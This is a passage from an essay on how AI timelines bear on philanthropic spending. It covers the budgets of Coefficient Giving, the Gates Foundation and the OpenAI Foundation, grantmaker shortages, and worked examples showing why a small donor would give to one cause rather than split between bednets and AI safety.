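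Toby Ord replied with forecasts he had collected in 2017 from staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people's median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These forecasts are a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford's effective altruists also had bad timelines, but the institute did not control Open Philanthropy's budget. Another participant had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. Neither participant identified a grantmaker of the kind Yudkowsky asked about.

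Open Philanthropy's best defense is that it funded AI safety when few others did, based on a 10% estimate in 2016 and without a short median timeline. Yudkowsky does not accept such an estimate as an excuse. Spending was probably too low even for long timelines, since funders were giving less than was optimal in Cook and Corlouer's model for a median of 2050.

After ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy moved in the direction its critics wanted. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) describes expanding its work on catastrophic risks after a chaotic couple of years. But Berger later judged that the organization had been too slow to spend on technical safety research in 2024. He also identified a gap in information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. The organization had recognized early that this work was important, but for several years no one on staff was clearly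 responsible for it. A funder that expected powerful AI soon would have made it a top priority.

Berger's expectations may have contributed to the small budgets, along with the reasons he gave at the time. In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he admitted that he had started each of the last few years expecting, on some level, that AI progress would probably slow down. Safety research was less productive before AI models improved, which is a reasonable defense of small budgets in 2018 but not in 2024.

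### Do long plans contradict what funders believe?

Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, similarly criticizes funders of other causes. Conrad makes grants for alternatives to meat and thinks transformative AI has at least a 50% chance of arriving within one to six years. Conrad argues that grantmakers outside AI have prepared for the money AI fortunes may bring but not for how AI could change their own fields. Conrad compares this with 2023 and 2024, when Donald Trump had roughly a 50% chance of returning to office and most global health funders did not prepare for how his return might affect foreign aid.

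If AI soon solves the scientific problems of growing meat from animal cells, one of Conrad's examples, government approval could become the main obstacle, so a funder might support work on regulation now. Conrad guesses that some such projects would do 10 to 100 times as much good as a funder's usual minimum if transformative AI arrived soon. A project that did 10 times the minimum in that case, and no good otherwise, would meet the minimum on average if early arrival had a 10% chance. At Conrad's probabilities of 25–60% within five years, it would do 2.5 to 6 times the minimum. Conrad wrote the post quickly and was about 70% confident in some version of its thesis, so these multiples are only a reason to look for such projects.

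The charge of inconsistency is more serious against a funder that has said it expects AI soon. David Manheim's *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) argues that the OpenAI Foundation thinks superintelligence is coming soon and should therefore plan to spend everything quickly. Bill Gates now expects AI to outperform people at most tasks soon, yet his foundation plans a flat budget through 2030. The charge is weaker against GiveWell, which has not published a view on AI timelines that its discount rate could contradict.

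A long plan can be reasonable even if the funder expects upheaval. The Gates Foundation's board approves a budget every year, so the foundation can change course before 2045. A funder may also find that the same grants look best whether AI arrives early or late, as GiveWell plausibly does with bednets. The OpenAI Foundation can argue that it needs time to build a staff.

These replies do not explain why a funder would skip cheap preparation. One percent of the Gates Foundation's budget is $90 million a year, at least three times what Coefficient Giving offered this summer to prepare health and development for transformative AI. The foundation could keep its 2045 closing date and still pay for work on faster drug approval or on replacing lost tax revenue.

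### Will the research be ready in time?

*We need unhobbled donors* (May 2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, argues that donors should give much more of their money now, partly because people and organizations need time to become useful. It reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision, which is 8–17% of the time left if AI arrives in three years.

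Grant programs built around themes can give too little weight to AI arriving soon. A team that funds the best technical research will support some projects that need five years, because its theme sets no deadline. Coefficient Giving's thematic teams hedge across timelines, so some of their grants will matter little if AI comes very soon.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the best reply. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A funder should consider how likely each future is and how much its money could achieve in it. Outreach to students, support for junior politicians and strengthening the safety field in China have more time to produce results if this automation comes later. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if it comes by 2027.

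Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power. If both dates are equally likely, a grant aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one aimed at 2035 to do as much good. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may achieve that. Forethought doubts that funders can, because new projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly.

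The 30–50% estimate rests on rough judgments, and Forethought presents the note as a draft for discussion. The note's argument about money concerns sums much larger than this year's $1.85 billion, so it supports saving part of a coming windfall more than it supports spending slowly today. If a funder thinks the 2027 case is a third more likely than the 2035 case, the required advantage nearly disappears.

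### Is the field short of people or money?

Many funders would answer all these criticisms by saying they cannot find enough people to make grants or run projects. In May 2026, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff appealed for grantmakers in a forum post, estimating that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

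This suggests that the field's returns do not decline smoothly as spending rises. Berger writes in his letter for Coefficient Giving that many of its best grants were far above its bar, but there was nothing to fund until someone had found a founder or helped build the organization. Another dollar in the AI budget may therefore achieve nothing this year, while another good grantmaker could allow millions of dollars to go to valuable projects.

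Delaying grants loses more value if timelines are short. Under the earlier formula for delay, with a 5% investment return, holding $30 million for a year loses about $0.6 million of expected value if the median arrival is ten years away, and $2.6 million if it is five. A funder with the shorter timeline should be willing to pay up to $2.6 million a year for a grantmaker who prevents the delay. Coefficient Giving competes for some staff with AI companies that pay millions. In March it was considering higher salaries but did not intend to match those companies' pay. On these figures, much higher salaries would be easy to justify if they attracted people who would otherwise refuse the job.

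A commenter who sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. He could immediately name five organizations he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund's part-time evaluators spend a month or two on applications and recommend millions in grants, so he wondered why Coefficient Giving could not do the same.

The appeal's author replied that some organizations wanted money from other funders, and that some had recently become able to spend more but were waiting for a grantmaker to reassess them. Others could do some good with extra money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. The organizations awaiting reassessment support the claim of a staff shortage, but hiring more grantmakers would not help those below the bar, because their problem is diminishing returns.

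The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results since then partly support the commenter. Manifund reports that twelve part-time evaluators recommended $63 million across 115 grants in the fund's main 2026 round, more than twice the upper end of the fund's original estimate. Nearly half the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. But the organizers admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and they withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements. These problems would give Coefficient Giving reason to worry about copying the process at ten times the size.

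Small projects may still be short of money. In another program Manifund describes, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available funded only 33 projects. Political work also lacks the right kind of money. Manifund expected the 2026 US elections to absorb roughly $20 billion, but *We need unhobbled donors* notes that most AI safety money is tax-deductible, which restricts its use for lobbying.

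### Have larger grants and faster approvals solved the problem?

Larger grants have helped each grantmaker direct more money. Manifund counts 232 grants for 2025 on two Coefficient Giving lists covering AI and catastrophic risks, with an average size of $1.8 million. By mid-October, the lists showed 88 grants for 2026, averaging $3.3 million. Including a $160 million grant to Resolution that was missing from the lists raises the 2026 average to about $5 million.

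Faster approval helps less with the slowest part of the work. According to the May appeal, most of the new staff time would probably go to developing strategy, finding gaps, and recruiting founders to fill them. This takes far longer per dollar than judging an application. Coefficient Giving had closed one call for proposals to make time for this work.

Coefficient Giving's newer programs do address this bottleneck. Project Tailwind offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. In September, Coefficient Giving also gave its career grants program to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and decides on these grants in 12 days on average. Handing over small grants leaves Coefficient Giving's staff more time for large projects.

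Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main limit in September, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs. This may reflect a shortage of managers, since according to the May appeal, experienced staff can supervise only so many new people. The two editions of the bulletin show the organization's total staff growing from about 180 in July to 217 in November.

### Can a funder avoid choosing between timelines?

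Coefficient Giving's other main reply is that most of its AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Forethought adds that projects aimed at AI arriving soon also build a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI comes later.

This works well when a funder can afford every good project, but less well when grantmakers are scarce. Suppose a grantmaker has time for only one project, either a training program or a security project. The training program does 1 unit of good if transformative AI arrives within three years and 10 if it arrives later. The security project does 8 units if AI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late. Both are worth doing in either case, but the security project is the better choice only if the chance of early arrival is above 50%.

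The two replies therefore conflict. If staff time is the main limit, a funder has to choose between good projects, and its AI timelines should affect the choice. It also cannot postpone all the long-term work, because some of it has to start now to be ready in the 2030s.

### What would taking short timelines seriously look like?

A funder whose median forecast for AI's arrival is five years away would spend quickly and prioritize projects that could finish before then. It would also look for inexpensive ways to prepare its other programs.

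| What one would expect to see | What funders have done |
|---|---|
| Much faster spending before 2030 | Coefficient Giving has roughly doubled its giving this year. The OpenAI Foundation gives less than 1% of its assets a year, and the Gates Foundation plans a flat budget. |
| Staff and money reserved for an early arrival | Coefficient Giving has a team for this but has not said how much money it directs. |
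| Decisions within weeks | Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant in 12 days, but its open calls for training and other field-building projects allow three months. |
| Preparation in other causes | Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for health and development. The Gates Foundation mainly funds AI tools. |

The right spending rate is uncertain. For a ten-year timeline, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* recommends giving 5% of capital a year, about a quarter of the first-year rate under the Dickens rule.

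Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate". They are in their early forties. If they gave away their wealth in equal annual amounts over 40 years and earned 5% a year on the remainder, they would give about 6% of the starting amount each year. That is close to the slower recommendation for a ten-year timeline and far below the Dickens rule. For a five-year median timeline, that rule recommends spending 30% a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments of at least $2.1 billion this year would match that rate only if the fortune funding them were about $7 billion, and some of those commitments cover several years.

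Funders' choice of projects may show more about how much weight they give to short timelines than their total spending does. The May appeal said that Coefficient Giving had put more effort into starting new organizations as its timelines shortened. Of the appeal's examples, this makes sense for a scorecard that rates AI companies, which a small team could publish within months, but less so for technology to verify international agreements on AI if a new organization would need until 2031 to make it work.

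## How should an individual donor divide their giving?

A large funder divides its money because each further dollar in a field does less good than the one before. This effect is negligible for someone who gives $5,000 a year. If GiveWell grants $1 billion this year and η is 0.375, an extra $5,000 lowers the value of GiveWell's last dollar by about two parts in a million. A donor who thinks one cause is even slightly better than another therefore has no reason to split the $5,000 between them.

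The economist Steven Landsburg made the best-known version of this argument in *Giving your all* (1997). He imagines a donor planning to give to both CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. If the donor picks CARE for the first $100 because its work seems more important, the next $100 should go there too, since the first gift has barely reduced world hunger. Hearing that a stranger had just given to CARE would not change the donor's mind, so the donor's own earlier gift should not either. *Charitable Diversity* (2007), a blog post, quotes his contrast with investing, where buying Microsoft shares goes a long way toward adding technology stocks to a portfolio, so the investor can move on to something else.

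*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. For small gifts x_1 to x_n, the total good u is approximately:

u(x) ≈ u(0) + g_1x_1 + … + g_nx_n

Here g_i is the good that an extra dollar does at charity i. The sum is largest when the whole gift goes to the charity with the highest g. *Philanthropic diversification*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the argument fails for very large gifts and very small charities. But if η is 1, a $5,000 gift to a new charity that spends $100,000 a year lowers the charity's g by only about 5%. Splitting the gift would then make sense only if the g of the donor's second choice were within about 5% of the first's.

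Uncertainty about AI timelines does not change this result. Suppose a gift to bednets does one unit of good for certain, while a gift to AI safety does three units if AI arrives soon and nothing otherwise. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the safety gift does 1.2 units on average and an even split does 1.1. A donor who worries about the worst futures for the world might give them more weight, but would still choose whichever cause did best after that weighting. Risk aversion supports a split only if the donor cares about having personally achieved something.

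### Why people split anyway

In *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, the journalist Felix Salmon objects that the total a person gives is not fixed. Someone moved by two appeals may give more than someone who allows themselves only one. If the second cause does half as much good per dollar as the first, an even split does as much good as giving $5,000 to the first alone only if the donor's total rises to about $6,700.

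Salmon also says that people do not give purely selflessly. That may explain why they split their gifts, but it does little to justify splitting. As a post on the economics site Econlib (2008) argues, donors who give to feel better about themselves feel better only because they believe their gift improves the world.

Moral uncertainty is a stronger reason to split donations. Giving What We Can's *How do I choose among these charities and funds?* estimates that $5,000 could improve the lives of at least 50,000 chickens, or pay for about a week of research on problems such as AI alignment. GiveWell estimates that a similar sum saves roughly one human life. Donors who can compare chickens and people on a common scale should still pick one cause, but those who think no such scale exists might divide their money as a fair compromise between moral views. As with large funders, this does not justify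 splitting money between AI timelines.

Giving to several groups can also keep a donor interested and teach them something. An anonymous donor, regrantorfan, whose gifts have ranged from tiny to millions of dollars, suggests asking a charity for its goals and checking a year later whether it met them. A small second gift is enough for this. If $500 of the $5,000 goes to a charity half as good as the best one, the donor loses only 5% of the possible impact.

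Small gifts can influence other people too. A political group can point to its number of donors as evidence of public support, and a public gift may encourage friends to give.

Few professional grantmakers seem to follow Landsburg's advice with their own money. Coefficient Giving (2025) published short accounts from 13 staff members of their personal giving that year. Nine reported giving to more than one recipient, and three chose a single one. Lewis Bollard, who leads its farm animal work, gives to many groups mostly to show moral support, since the grants he helps direct at work are much larger. Olivia Larsen gave everything to GiveWell's All Grants Fund because she had worked at GiveWell and trusted its research. None of the 13 cited AI timelines as a reason, and several divided their money among global health charities, which does little to hedge against uncertainty about when AI will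 arrive.

Splitting also takes time. Regrantorfan has seen young donors agonize over dividing $500 among 20 charities and funds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* advises people making small gifts to check only as much as is worth the effort.

### What advisers recommend

Advisers to individual donors say much more about causes and funds than about when AI will arrive. Giving What We Can thinks pooled funds, in which specialists choose the grants, are the best option for most donors. It asks donors to choose a cause based on their values, including how comfortable they are with uncertainty and how much they care about present versus future suffering. It suggests that people who can't decide split their money through its All Causes bundle, because many have told it that indecision at first kept them from giving.

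Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* lists funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The health fund currently passes all its money to GiveWell. The catastrophic risks fund covers "rogue AI", pandemics and nuclear war, but Giving What We Can does not say when it expects advanced AI or tell donors to hurry.

Giving What We Can comes closest to discussing timelines on its page about the Transformative AI Fund, which the grantmaking group EA Funds launched in August 2026. *Transformative AI Fund* warns that AI systems "may soon match or exceed people on most cognitive work". The fund typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 to people and groups starting new projects, so a $5,000 donation could cover up to half of a small grant. Giving What We Can accepts donations for the fund but does not yet recommend it, because the managers are new and have no track record. It expects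 to evaluate the fund in early 2027, which is a long wait for a donor who thinks transformative AI may arrive in 2028.

Coefficient Giving's staff publish suggestions for individual donors each year. The December 2025 list (Coefficient Giving, 2025) has one suggestion for each of seven areas and does not rank the areas. Alexander Berger recommended GiveWell, and the technical AI safety team recommended METR, which takes no funding from AI companies. The list also includes Cures Within Reach, which tests whether cheap existing drugs can treat other diseases. Such trials can help patients much sooner than developing a new drug, so they suit short timelines, though the staff did not discuss AI timelines.

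Regrantorfan also favors pooled funds, and lists five from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. The five funds cover climate, global catastrophic risks, global health, the long-term future and rapid response. But almost no professional fund specializes in dividing money between causes, so most donors have to make that choice themselves. Regrantorfan mentions Rethink Priorities, which runs a cross-cause fund, as one of the few exceptions. Choosing a fund is also harder in AI safety than in global health, because AI safety has fewer funds, they disagree more and their results are harder to judge.

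### How Giving What We Can discounts future gifts

People who take the Giving What We Can pledge promise to give 10% of their income, usually until they retire. To estimate what the pledge is worth, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) discounts their future gifts by 3.5% a year, following the UK Treasury. A more conservative estimate uses 5%, partly to allow for the chance that Giving What We Can closes. The evaluation discounts future gifts because a charity that receives money early can spend it or invest it until a better use comes along.

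At a 3.5% discount rate, the value of the average pledger's recorded lifetime gifts falls from about $88,000 to $53,000. Neither rate includes a separate allowance for transformative AI. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, with a median of ten years, and gifts made after that did no good, the same formula would give about $28,000.

In an earlier forum discussion, someone asked a member of the research team whether the evaluation allowed for existential risk. The staff member replied that a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over a century adds only about 0.2% a year, and that changes in charities' cost-effectiveness mattered more. Speaking personally, they were unsure how the possibility of transformative AI should affect Giving What We Can, but did not think the organization should focus on a single cause such as AI. The calculation is a poor guide for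 anyone with short timelines because it spreads the risk evenly over 100 years and leaves out futures in which AI makes donations unnecessary.

### Does a large funder cancel out a small gift?

A $5,000 donation to GiveWell is unlikely to lead Coefficient Giving to give $5,000 less this year, because Coefficient Giving has already committed a fixed $1 billion. Extra donations instead let GiveWell lower its bar for funding and support more programs.

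Some offsetting is more likely over several years, because Coefficient Giving tries to keep its bar equal to GiveWell's. If other donors gave GiveWell enough to lower its bar, Coefficient Giving might send GiveWell less and spend more on its other health and wellbeing work. The small donor's gift would then, in effect, pay for some of that work. GiveWell's bar is 6x and Coefficient Giving's is about 4.5x in the same units, so even a complete offset would lose only about a quarter of the value of a gift that just met GiveWell's bar, and none of it if the bars were equal.

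Coefficient Giving says its $1 billion should not lead donors to favor either GiveWell or Coefficient's other health and wellbeing work, because it aims to keep the funding bars for the two close. This advice does not help a donor choose between health and AI safety.

Offsetting can also happen in AI safety if a large funder gives less to a group that has found other donors. When the staff recommended METR, it had no Coefficient Giving grant that a donor's gift could displace.

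The founder of the fund for mid-sized health charities advised people giving thousands to carry on as before, arguing that grants at 6x are still among the best that an ordinary donor can fund. GiveWell has also promised to tell donors if it grows so large that they have better options. The founder advised donors of millions to build up other organizations, which fits the exception to Landsburg's argument. A $2 million gift can be most of a young charity's budget, so returns fall as the donor gives more, and a donor on that scale can afford to pay someone to look for good projects.

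Another forum participant suggested that all of GiveWell's other donors could fund smaller groups this year and return later. The GiveWell employee who had seen no reason to treat $1 billion as the limit disagreed. The employee was also becoming more worried that transformative AI would come soon, and so cared more about helping people quickly. Even so, the employee was giving about a fifth of their own donations this year to an incubator of new charities, which usually need time to grow.

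### An example with $5,000 a year

Suppose a donor plans to give $5,000 a year for five years, starting today, and is choosing between bednets and AI safety. One unit is the good that $5,000 of bednets does today. The numbers are invented:

- Each year of waiting makes a gift 5% more valuable, because savings earn a return and the donor learns more.
- Gifts made once AI has arrived do nothing.
- A safety gift takes two years to produce results. Made today, it does three units of good if AI arrives in three years and half a unit if AI arrives in 30.

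| Plan | AI arrives after 3 years | AI arrives after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets, $5,000 a year | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| AI safety, $5,000 a year | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Even split, $5,000 a year | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Bednets, $25,000 now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AI safety, $25,000 now | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| Even split, $25,000 now | 10.0 | 3.8 |

The even split always does as much good as the average of the two single-cause plans, so it is never the best choice. If these are the only two possible dates, yearly gifts to bednets are best when the chance of early arrival is below about 20%, and giving everything to AI safety now is best above that. This threshold depends heavily on the guess that an early safety gift does three units of good. If it did only one, bednets would be at least as good at any probability.

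The case for giving early also differs between causes. A donor committed to bednets should give all $25,000 now only if the chance of early arrival is above about 22%. For a donor committed to AI safety, the threshold is about 3%, because most of the yearly gifts would come too late to help. If AI were slow to reach places with malaria, later bednet gifts would still save lives, so AI would give the donor no reason to hurry.

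A donor may also stop giving. Whitfield found that 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year, but only about 30% do so five years after starting. Some of the rest may give without recording it, though surveys found little sign that most do. If the donor's expected gifts fell in the same proportion, the yearly bednet plan would be worth only 3.7 units even with AI 30 years away, and giving $25,000 now would be better on either timeline.

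Few people who give $5,000 a year can spare $25,000 at once, and regrantorfan, who relied on savings during a career change, warns against donating every spare dollar. Giving two years' donations now is a cheaper way to act on short timelines. Putting the money in a donor-advised fund would stop the donor from taking it back, but in this example the money does no good until it reaches a charity.
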